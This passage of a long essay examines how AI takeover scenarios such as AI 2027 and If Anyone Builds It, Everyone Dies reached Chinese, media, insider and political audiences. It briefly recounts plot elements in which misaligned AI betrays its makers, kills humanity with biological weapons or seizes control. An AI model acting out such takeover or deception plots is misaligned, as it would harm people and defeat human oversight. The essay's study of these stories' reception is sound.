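Durán hoped that being a bestseller would "erode some of the lingering hesitancy" established media organisations had about him. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have had a similar idea, since their book's website puts "The New York Times Bestseller" above the title. They can use the label indefinitely, and few people who see it will know that the book spent only one week on the hardcover list. If the label persuades a radio producer to interview the authors or a legislator's aide to open a copy, the insiders who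 ordered early will have helped the book reach outsiders.

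## How the message changes as it spreads

Most people who know *AI 2027* probably know it from a retelling, and every reteller chose what to keep. They had plenty to cut, since the PDF has 71 pages and two endings, and *AI 2027* does not treat the year in its title as certain. Writers in China had an extra reason to cut parts of the story, in which Chinese spies steal an American AI and China's own AI later betrays the Communist Party.

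### What readers in China received

Researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs shortly after the launch and described nine items, all from 4 to 6 April 2025. The most prominent was an article by Xinzhiyuan, an outlet that covers AI. Its headline was about a doomsday timeline in which humans become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The article appeared on WeChat less than a day after the launch, then on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper.

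Xinzhiyuan removed every mention of China from its timeline of AI 2027's plot. It skipped mid-2026, when China recognizes the importance of AI, and February 2027, when Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2. It kept some criticism from Ali Farhadi, whom Kevin Roose had quoted in The New York Times, so it probably drew on Roose's article. Others seem to have copied Xinzhiyuan in turn, since several other Chinese posts repeated its mistake of giving the scenario's length as 76 pages.

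Some cuts are harder to explain. A blogger on Tencent News dropped the rivalry with America but kept the line about China waking up, joking that this had happened ahead of schedule. An account on the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of the Dwarkesh Patel interview with Chinese subtitles, stopping before the sections on racing China and on misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend. The uploader may have been cautious, or may not have wanted to subtitle another two hours. In the original's hopeful ending, a drone-assisted coup brings democracy to China. Another Chinese blog, not one of the nine items, changed this to "a series of struggles and compromises".

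One of the most faithful versions appeared on Juejin, a site for programmers, and had 24 views two weeks later. Its author called the scenario science fiction, and perhaps for that reason felt free to include the parts about spying and Taiwan.

The largest known audience was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the predictions had 155,480 views. The only full Chinese translation the researchers found, credited to Google's Gemini 2.5, had 105 views. Many of the Zhihu commenters seem to have read the story in English, so the translation's views probably undercount the people in China who read all of it. The Xinzhiyuan article may have had more readers than the thread, but there are no public figures for it.

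Zhihu users openly discussed China's role in the plot, and many disliked it. One found the scenario "full of anti-China sentiments". Others called it semi-science fiction and suspected its authors were trying to influence American policy. But one user took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up.

The Chinese authorities did not block the *AI 2027* website, even though the scenario includes a coup. Perhaps too few people were reading it to worry them. If so, writers and editors probably made most of the cuts themselves to stay out of trouble, but this is a guess. The sample is also very small, at nine items from three days, and two of the scenario's authors commented on the research before it came out.

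Xinzhiyuan was still covering the authors in November 2026, when it wrote about their latest forecast in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026; roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind"), on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). It reported the technical details carefully, separating figures backed by public evidence from guesses. But it left out the authors' call for a pause in AI development and an international agreement, and their warning that China could probably steal the recipe for training the most advanced AI.

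The danger of extinction can be discussed in China. Four days after that article, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down, and there is no sign that *AI 2027* prompted the warning. Still, the warning suggests that China's role in the story is a more sensitive subject there than the deaths the story describes.

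### A story about racing China

Some readers of the English original also saw it as a story about China. A critic on LessWrong argued that the thriller plot overshadows the part about safety, so readers come away worried about losing an arms race. In the story, Chinese AI is always misaligned, while American AI can be fixed. The critic thought this made keeping AI safe and making sure America wins look like the same goal.

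The plot gives this reading some support. In the hopeful ending, the Americans slow down long enough to build a safer model and still come out ahead, and countries then join a world government with "obvious US control". A reader could easily conclude that America should race carefully, even though everybody loses in the race ending.

Kokotajlo and colleagues did not intend this. They wrote that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and added in a footnote that they hope it doesn't come true. Another LessWrong user defended them by pointing out that what matters in the plot is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, not which country builds it.

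To show how officials read the story, the critic cited Vice President Vance, who worried that China would not join a pause. But U.S. officials had treated China as the country's main rival for years, so Vance could have had the same worry without *AI 2027*.

Other readers thought the authors had underestimated China. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained said China might match or overtake the United States, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that many people shared his doubts. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, a year after the launch, forecasters who had contributed to the project's research compared the plot with real events. They found China "noticeably absent" so far and took this as a sign that it would matter less than the story suggests.

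*AI 2040* should be harder to read as a case for racing China, because its "linchpin", according to Astral Codex Ten, is a joint system with China for regulating AI. But the team's November 2026 update recommends an international agreement and warns about Chinese theft in the same paragraph. Someone who already wants to race China could quote the warning and leave out the recommendation.

### The year in the title

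The authors hedged the date from the first day, when Astral Codex Ten announced *AI 2027* under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo had liked having a year in the title because *What 2026 Looks Like* had one. Someone later defended the title by arguing that others would have attracted less attention. That is probably true, but the title also spread much further than the subtitle.

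For Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2027 was only the mode, or most likely year, for human-level AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. They explained the difference with an example. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. The most likely story includes none of them, because each is unlikely. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

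Readers focused on the year anyway. The trade news site DIGIT suggested that 2027 might be "the tipping point". Even the sceptics who offered to bet against the authors mostly wanted to bet on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team said that making the same bet too many times would get boring.

The medians of two of the authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved later during 2025. These are their forecasts for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks:

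| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November 2025 the team added its note about the date to the website, and at the end of December it released a new forecasting model. Journalists then reported that the predicted apocalypse had been delayed. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) was typical in treating the date as a deadline.

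AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to articles in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and listed three kinds of mistake. Some journalists implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, which made the delay look about a year longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since the launch. Some attributed the default dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates were based on Lifland's assumptions.

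The authors were partly to blame for the last two mistakes. They admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates by default. They were less responsible for Inc's headline, which claimed Kokotajlo predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, although humanity survives until mid-2030 in the race ending.

Even a more careful article, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, got the statistics slightly wrong. It said that 2027 had never been a certainty, but called it a "central estimate", which normally means a median or an average.

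In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo now expected AI to be able to replace a company's software engineers by mid-2028 rather than late 2029, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Rabatin (2026) missed this change in *The AGI Race Is Real. The 2027 Deadline Is Marketing*, a June post on a personal website. The post, which is labelled "Fact-checked", told readers that the authors had pushed the date back to 2032.

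The forecast dates changed slightly in August and a lot in November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was causing most of the current speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Kokotajlo had held roughly the same view in April 2025. Someone who had read only the title of the original scenario was now closer to the authors' view than someone who had read the January corrections.

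The update's title says it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", while the first paragraph warns of possible errors in the modelling. Defense One, a news site for people who work in defence, ran *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline about superintelligent AI arriving "as soon as next year". The headline's "may" kept some of the uncertainty, but "superintelligent" is a looser term than those in the forecast.

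Xinzhiyuan explained in its article on 凤凰网 that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. The summary published with the article misreported this as a forecast that had moved forward by five months. The forecast had moved by more than that, since even Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at only 50%. Anyone who shared the link without reading the article would have passed on the mistake.

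*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long survey of reactions, also covers sceptics' views, but most readers of the newsletter it appeared in already follow AI closely.

### The missing ending

The two endings of AI 2027 are easy to separate, because someone who retells only the race ending still has a complete story. The authors wrote that ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

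TechCentral.ie told its readers in a short account that the scenario "predicted" the destruction of humanity. Liu Wei, a Chinese blogger, also included only the race ending. A Bilibili video covered the slowdown ending instead and told viewers to look up the other one themselves. Nobody has counted how often retellings leave out an ending, so these examples show only that it happens.

Douglas Burns, a journalist who normally writes about politics, described the story in *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a column in the Iowa newspaper Cityview. He called it the most frightening thing he had read since Annie Jacobsen's book about nuclear war. He quoted the passage in which AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons, but also three paragraphs of the hopeful ending, which he called utopian. The headline leaves out the hopeful ending.

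Burns compared unregulated research to unpoliced streets, and doubted that governments that had failed to control social media would act in time. He didn't conclude that America must beat China. He is only one reader, but he took away the lesson about safety that the LessWrong critic expected the thriller plot to hide.

Burns also treated details of the plot as forecasts. But on a podcast about AI safety research, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the particular goals the authors gave their fictional AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He said any detail that specific is unlikely because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. Repeating such details without the odds makes the authors sound much surer than they are.

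### Are these stories advertisements?

Companies that sell AI benefit if people think it will soon be immensely powerful, even if people also think it is dangerous. Versions of this complaint predate *AI 2027*. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that OpenAI advertised future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", and that such ideas, long popular in parts of Silicon Valley, were reaching presidents and prime ministers.

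The LessWrong critic went further and called the scenario effectively OpenAI propaganda. The fictional OpenBrain resembles OpenAI and follows a similar strategy. In the slowdown ending, the government takes computing power from OpenBrain's American rivals and gives it to OpenBrain. The critic argued that Kokotajlo had spent years seeing the world from inside OpenAI and that his disagreement with it was fairly small, but did not think the company had ordered the story.

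A review in Inference Magazine made a milder version of this point, recommending that readers treat Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario both as a serious forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI companies' intellectual world. The scenario's opening does draw on that world, citing predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that human-level AI would arrive within five years. All three companies were raising or spending huge sums based on similar predictions.

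The AI 2027 team replies that it was trying to be accurate, and that it invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. In its footnote, the team also rejects presenting a wish as a forecast in the hope of making it come true. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety and publicly criticised its restrictions on what former employees could say. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published a story about how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world, which suggests it was not trying to flatter AI companies. By November 2026 the team wanted the whole industry to pause.

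This is a good answer to the charge that they meant to promote AI companies, but a weaker one to the charge that they did so by accident. An investor could read *AI 2027*, ignore its warning about extinction and buy shares in whichever company most resembles OpenBrain. No public evidence shows whether the story had that effect, and the companies were already making bold claims about their products.

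### Rival scenarios

The authors hoped that people who disagreed would write their own versions, and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. The first they publicised was *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The authors agreed that this could happen.

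A rival scenario is a more useful response than most news coverage because it shows which events would have to go differently. Writing one also takes far more work than writing an article about a deadline, so mostly people who already follow the subject do it. The AI Futures Project has since published its own variations, including one in which several superhuman AIs compete for control. Alexander also wrote a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the same month as *AI 2027* that predicts AI will change society gradually. That November, Asterisk magazine published an article on what the two camps have in common.

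*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, shows how different scenarios can look when they are written for European policymakers. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one organisation dominates or many compete. In one, AI hits technical limits, talk of an arms race between America and China fades, and smaller models run on people's own phones. Even that scenario can end badly, with criminals using freely available AI to attack businesses and local governments.

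It is unclear whether *AI 2027* prompted CFG's project. The project's ten endings make it harder to mistake one scenario for a prediction. They may also make the work harder to retell, because a journalist can't fit ten endings into a headline but can reduce *AI 2027* to one year and one catastrophe.

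## How much of the audience was already inside

No public survey seems to have asked readers of *AI 2027*, the Clippy story or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* whether they belonged to the AI safety community before reading. The closest surveys mostly ask people in or near the community how they got there. They could show that a story drew people in, but they miss readers who stayed outside the community.

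### How people say they found the subject

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, twice asked people working on catastrophic risks what had shaped their careers. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) covers LessWrong's readers, and Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises part of a survey of effective altruists. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers people who took an introductory AI safety course. The most recent source, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about the book.

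| Survey | When | Responses | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's career surveys | 2020 and 2023 | about 200 and about 350 | People the funder invited because it thought their work promising |
| AI safety course survey | about 2022 | 61 | People who saw an announcement on LessWrong |
| LessWrong survey | 2023 | 558 | Volunteers, over 32 days |
| Effective altruism survey | 2024 | about 1,850 | Volunteers, mostly from a direct email, 80,000 Hours or Astral Codex Ten |
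| Harvard audience | March 2026 | 89 | People who went to the talk and answered questions before and after it |

Four of the five surveys took place before *AI 2027* came out, so they couldn't have measured its effect. The Harvard survey asked how much people had heard about AI risk, but not where they had heard about it.

In the older surveys, respondents mainly credited organisations and friends. In 2023, about 125 of Open Philanthropy's 350 respondents listed 80,000 Hours among their four main influences, about 90 listed university groups, 45 listed Yudkowsky's writing and 40 listed the rest of LessWrong. In the 2024 survey, 18% of effective altruists had first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 16% from 80,000 Hours. Of the 111 people who named a book, about five chose Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which is fiction but not a takeover story. That question was also about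 effective altruism, and many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare instead of AI.

Of the 136 people who had come to effective altruism through a podcast, half named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, which has a large general audience. Harris later interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares about their book, so a future survey may include a few people who came to effective altruism through that interview.

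How people find a survey affects its results. Nearly 15% of the effective altruists surveyed had followed a link from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Excluding these respondents lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism through the blog from 8.4% to 4.6%. The problem is more extreme in the blog's own reader survey, *ACX Survey Results 2025*, because hardly anyone who doesn't read the blog would have seen it.

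LessWrong's survey got 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. Screwtape advertised the 2023 survey in one place at a time and tracked how many responses each brought in. An organiser of AI Safety Support's survey commented on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* that about half the responses had probably come from Robert Miles's YouTube audience, judging by when they arrived. Those results could therefore overstate how many people came to AI safety through YouTube.

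*Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a survey that asked where people had first come across AI safety. Its organisers shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum and in an AI safety group on Facebook, and expected about 100 responses. They planned a different version for people outside those communities. That version would be far more useful here, but no results from it seem to be public.

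Protest groups might attract more outsiders. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. This is one organiser's impression, and it doesn't show what those members had read. The director, a maths teacher, became involved mainly through LessWrong posts and private discussions.

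The subject may also be reaching experienced professionals. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 people trying to move into the field, who averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and healthcare. Five of them described a growing public discussion of AI risk that was reaching professionals well outside the community. The article doesn't connect this to any particular story. Most of the 18 had come forward after an earlier article by the same writers, so they were already following AI safety to some extent.

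### The case that the stories preach to insiders

Gwern wrote the Clippy story as a reply on LessWrong. Kokotajlo first heard about the dangers of AI on LessWrong and learned to write about them there, and its staff later built his website. MIRI asked its supporters to preorder the book, and 80,000 Hours promoted its video to half a million newsletter subscribers. Insiders heard about every launch first, and they also had the most reason to read or watch to the end.

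The vocabulary narrows the audience further. People who have spent decades in other professions struggle with it even when they want to join the field. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, including its events and vocabulary, more than professional competence. If the language is hard for people who are trying to join the field, a story that uses it will probably lose many readers who only wanted a story.

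The subject may put off outsiders more than insiders, who have had years to get used to it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that engaging the public directly on extinction may not be viable, partly because people avoid reminders of their own mortality.

"Something Big Is Happening", a viral essay on X by the investor Matt Shumer, isn't a takeover story, but it drew a similar complaint in February 2026. It urges people who know little about AI to start using it quickly, and Shumer said he had been looking for a way to explain the technology to his parents. Abram Brown, in the technology publication The Information, doubted that it would convert many parents. Brown, whose own mother isn't on X, compared relying on such an essay to "proselytizing at a church cookout".

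Brown had no figures on who read Shumer's essay, but the comparison explains how a post can get a huge response without reaching anyone new, if the people sharing it all follow one another. It fits the Clippy story fairly well, but *AI 2027* less well, since that story also got onto Glenn Beck's radio show and the BBC.

### Who came to a talk about the book

The Harvard survey is the closest thing to direct evidence about a takeover story's audience, although it covers a talk, and most of the book isn't a story. The organisers publicised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the Harvard Book Store's mailing list, neither of which is focused on AI safety. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

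Of those 89 people, 47% said they had already heard or read a great deal about the argument that AI threatens humanity, or considered themselves experts. Another 35% had heard a moderate amount and 17% a little. Only one person had heard nothing. Otto estimated in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that about a quarter of Americans were aware of existential risk from AI. The gap is very large, though the two surveys asked different questions.

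The audience also largely agreed with Soares before he spoke, with 93% saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Changes in AI since then could explain some of the difference, but people who think the danger is nonsense had little reason to attend an event for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even if a bookshop invited them.

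Soares was mostly speaking to people who were already worried, but many of them had probably never spent time on LessWrong. Only ten people in the audience called themselves experts, and half worked outside academia. People who had heard little about the subject were about as worried beforehand as people who had heard a lot.

Someone who had heard a great deal about AI risk wasn't necessarily an insider, because by March 2026 they could have learned it from The New York Times, AI in Context's videos or the book. Takeover stories may be part of the reason so many people in the audience already knew the argument.

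Soares co-wrote both the study and the book, and half of the audience is missing from the results. The researchers also asked about prior exposure only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

### How many insiders there are to reach

The AI safety community is small enough that insiders can make up only a limited share of a large audience. Over 10,000 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Lightcone guessed in 2024 that LessWrong had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users. If all 30,000 had visited the *AI 2027* website in 2025, they would have made up 0.6% of its 5 million users.

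That may be too low, because many insiders don't use LessWrong regularly. But even if all 500,000 subscribers to the 80,000 Hours newsletter were insiders who visited the site, they would have made up only 10% of its users. If AI agents had doubled the traffic figures, the share would be 20%. Counting all of LessWrong's 4.2 million users in 2025 as insiders would give a much higher share, but most of them were presumably passing through from a link or a search.

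Insiders therefore can't have been most of the website's visitors, unless the community is far larger than it appears. They could still have been a large share of the people who read the whole thing. If 100,000 people finished it, including all 30,000 active LessWrong users, insiders would be 30% of those who finished but under 1% of visitors.

Working in AI doesn't make someone an insider. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in about 2022, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*. Any of the other 61% who read a takeover story would have been outsiders, even though they knew more about neural networks than most of the AI safety community does.

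### Insiders who run AI companies

A story posted only on LessWrong can still reach the people who run AI companies if they already read the site. In its 2024 appeal for donations, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone claimed that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It listed the five as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, and gave evidence for all but Meta.

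The evidence is strongest for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early poster on LessWrong and credits Yudkowsky with his decision to work on human-level AI. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, says that a substantial fraction of Anthropic's leaders read or write there. It doesn't name them, but it is in a good position to know.

Lightcone says LessWrong heavily influenced OpenAI's founding team, and mentions that co-founder Ilya Sutskever attended a rationality workshop in 2015. Attending a workshop is weak evidence of heavy influence, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. Greg Brockman was enthusiastic about Yudkowsky's writing before he co-founded the company, which is better evidence. The case for xAI rests on Elon Musk, who Lightcone says has clearly read a lot of LessWrong and was strongly influenced by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That book is the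 only item on the list that contains anything like a takeover story.

Lightcone was asking for money when it made this claim, and much of its evidence is one insider's knowledge of other insiders. The claim is probably right in a loose sense, because "influenced" can mean many things. Legg and Musk seem to have accepted that superhuman AI was possible and might be dangerous, and then started companies to build it. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop those companies, so by his standards, reaching these decision-makers may have made things worse.

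Some executives were already insiders, which also makes it harder to judge the reach of later stories. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after people there had read his 2021 essay, which shows that a forum post can reach a powerful company. But an executive who praises *AI 2027* today may have held much the same view for a decade.

Lightcone admitted that LessWrong's influence was less clear outside Silicon Valley. Insiders' prominence could even be a handicap there. When Kokotajlo donated to Lightcone, he suggested that presidents and their advisers might take the danger seriously if they heard about it from professors like Geoffrey Hinton, but not from "nerdy weirdos like many of us here".

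### An insider's essay that reached investors

Leopold Aschenbrenner was an insider too when he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He had co-founded an effective altruism group at Columbia University and worked for a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He then joined the OpenAI team looking for ways to control superhuman AI, until the company fired him in April 2024. His 165-page essay argues that AI is improving quickly enough to reach superintelligence soon and that the United States must not fall behind, but it doesn't tell a takeover story.

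Fortune reported that founders and investors shared Aschenbrenner's essay eagerly and that policymakers and national security officials passed it around. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Fortune relied on interviews with more than a dozen people and had no readership figures. The fund is in one way better evidence than page views, because its investors had to risk their own money, but it doesn't show how many of them read all 165 pages. It also gained 47% in the first half of 2025, which would attract investors even if they doubted the essay's argument.

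Some of the fund's first backers already knew Aschenbrenner. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and the investor Nat Friedman had contacted him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Collison has said that Gwern may have had the best record on AI since about 2019. Neither backer works in AI safety, so they would probably count as outsiders here, but both knew insiders' writing.

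An expert in AI governance told Fortune that the ideas in the essay were already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies, and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. Aschenbrenner also gave powerful readers a use for them. Investors could buy shares in chipmakers and power companies, and officials could argue for competing harder with China. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks the same people to help stop the technology, which is much harder to persuade investors to do.

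Many AI safety researchers felt betrayed because they thought Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad that more people had heard them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI when Aschenbrenner did, called the essay one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. He had expected a general or a national security official to read it and demand action. He later worried that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI would use it to justify doing so, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

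## What politicians and officials have read

JD Vance, the American vice president, is probably the most senior official who has said in public that he read a takeover story. He mentioned it in one sentence of a podcast in May 2025 and didn't give the story's name. Most claims that these stories influence governments have even less behind them. The evidence comes in roughly five grades, with the weakest first:

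| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authors report unnamed readers or players in government | Congressional staffers who played the *AI 2027* team's role-playing game | Who they were, and whether it changed their minds |
| A politician says they read the story | Vance on a podcast | How much he read, and how much he believed |
| Someone uses the story in an official record | Representative Brad Sherman holding up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing | Whether he already held that view |
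| Officials ask an author for advice | Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee | Whether the story was the reason they asked |
| Witnesses or documents connect a story to a policy | Ronald Reagan's review of computer security after the film *WarGames* | Whether the policy would have come anyway |

The order is only rough, because private influence leaves little trace.

### Players without names

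Officials rarely announce what they read, so a story's authors are often the only source on who has read it. Kokotajlo's team lists congressional staffers among the past players of its four-hour game but doesn't name them. Leaving out the names is reasonable, since a staffer's opinions can embarrass their boss, but it also means journalists can't ask the players what they thought.

Officials already know this kind of game, called a tabletop exercise, because armed forces and emergency services use it to rehearse crises. Players have to react to what the others do. A staffer playing the president might have to decide whether to slow down AI development when China may not, while a reader doesn't have to make that decision. The game also takes more than twice as long as reading *AI 2027*. It reaches far fewer people than the text but probably affects each of them more, though only a survey before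 and after the game could confirm that.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these exercises, so the early players helped shape the story before publication.

### What Vance said

In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) interviewed the vice president in Rome, just after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration. They spent most of the hour on religion, immigration and trade. Near the end, Douthat brought up AI and mentioned that his previous guest had been making prophecies of doom. That guest was Kokotajlo, who appeared in the 15 May episode.

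Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance hadn't listened to the episode, but Douthat assured him he had the gist.

Vance didn't name the paper or its author, but there is little doubt that he meant *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo had come on the show to discuss. Vance may have found it soon after the launch, or his aides may have given it to him after looking up the show's recent guests. He could have read anything from the first few pages to all 71.

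None of the worries about AI that Vance had listed just before this involved a takeover. He feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to other people, that bank accounts would stop being secure, and that AI would disrupt communications in space. He was more cheerful about jobs, and said there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. Douthat remarked that this implied a fairly slow pace of change, and Vance agreed. Vance had read *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from an unreliable assistant to superintelligence in less than three years, but he still expected fairly slow change, at least in the economy.

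Douthat then asked whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Some admirers of *AI 2027* count this as a success, since a vice president treated a pause as an open question. That answer is better for them than a flat no, but Douthat raised the idea of a pause, and Vance might never have mentioned it himself.

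Vance's one suggestion was that the Church should provide the moral leadership on AI that the American government couldn't. Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that part of the interview.

### The following year

Vance returned to the podcast in June 2026 for the episode *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*. Douthat asked him about a peace deal with Iran, his new religious memoir and his disagreements with the pope, and neither mentioned AI. This is weak evidence that Vance had lost interest, since Douthat chose the questions and they were short of time.

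Vance was still discussing AI in May 2026, when he praised the pope's encyclical on the subject. Zeale, a Catholic news site, quoted him as hoping for the Church's help "if we make it through this successfully". Leo had already said he was thinking about AI before Vance gave his first interview to Douthat, so neither Vance nor *AI 2027* is likely to have prompted the encyclical.

In September 2026 Vance told a Christian podcaster that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He was partly bothered by people treating AI as a person, which sounds closer to his earlier worry about teenagers and chatbots than to anything in Kokotajlo's plot.

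Other influences also explain Vance's views better than one paper does. A news report that intuitivefred888 (2026) reposted on a blog describes him as largely supportive of AI and wary of regulating it. It attributes this to his years in venture capital, his friendships with technology leaders and his faith, and adds that polls had recently found voters worried about AI. According to The Blaze, Vance has also told Glenn Beck, the radio host who interviewed Kokotajlo, that America is only one or two years ahead of China and must not let it catch up.

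The administration's actions show little sign of *AI 2027*'s influence. Axios contrasted Vance's unease with the White House's support for deregulation and new data centres. In May 2026 a headline on Fortune's *JD Vance* page reported that technology billionaires had talked President Trump out of an executive order on AI. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how the vice president's views might become policy.

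Vance could still have argued for caution in private. In the second interview he said his job is to tell the president what he thinks and then support whatever the president decides, and that it would be wrong to "whine publicly" about a decision. He was talking about Iran, but if he treats AI the same way, outsiders wouldn't hear about any disagreement.

The political influence of *AI 2027* is hard to trace because it recommends no policy, so a legislator who believed all of it could use it to argue for either a pause or a faster race. The influence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is easier to trace because the book calls on governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, which none has done.

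### The book at a hearing

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He said "the title tells it all" and complained that AI companies weren't focused on the issue the book raised.

Sherman holding up the book on camera was excellent publicity for MIRI, and it depended on the book being a physical object, since holding up a website would have looked much less impressive. The title states the book's main claim, so anyone who saw the cover got that claim without opening the book. Sherman could have got it from the title too, so his remark doesn't show that he had read as far as the Sable story.

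Sherman's concern about AI also predates the book. In a 2007 speech, he called engineered intelligence an issue "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He cited experts who expected computers to exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, and described how intelligent computers could help design still more intelligent ones. He wondered whether the result would be more like the murderous HAL from *2001* or the well-meaning Data from *Star Trek*.

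That was eighteen years before the book came out. When Sherman held it up, some insiders were embarrassed to learn that a member of Congress had shared their concern for so long without their noticing. He was already convinced, so the book mainly helped him make his point to others. It may have reached some other members in the room, but there is no sign yet of what they did with it.

### A hearing that should have mentioned *AI 2027*

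On 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after the launch of *AI 2027*, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. If the scenario was widely discussed in Washington, this hearing was an obvious place to mention it, because Chinese spying and a race to superintelligence are central to its plot.

The 78-page transcript of the spoken proceedings in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025) doesn't mention Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* or any other takeover story by a researcher.

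Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*. He said it showed the last humans fighting an AI army that had escaped human control, and called this scenario a "wake-up call for Congress". He then announced he was working on a bill to require very advanced AI to follow human values and the law.

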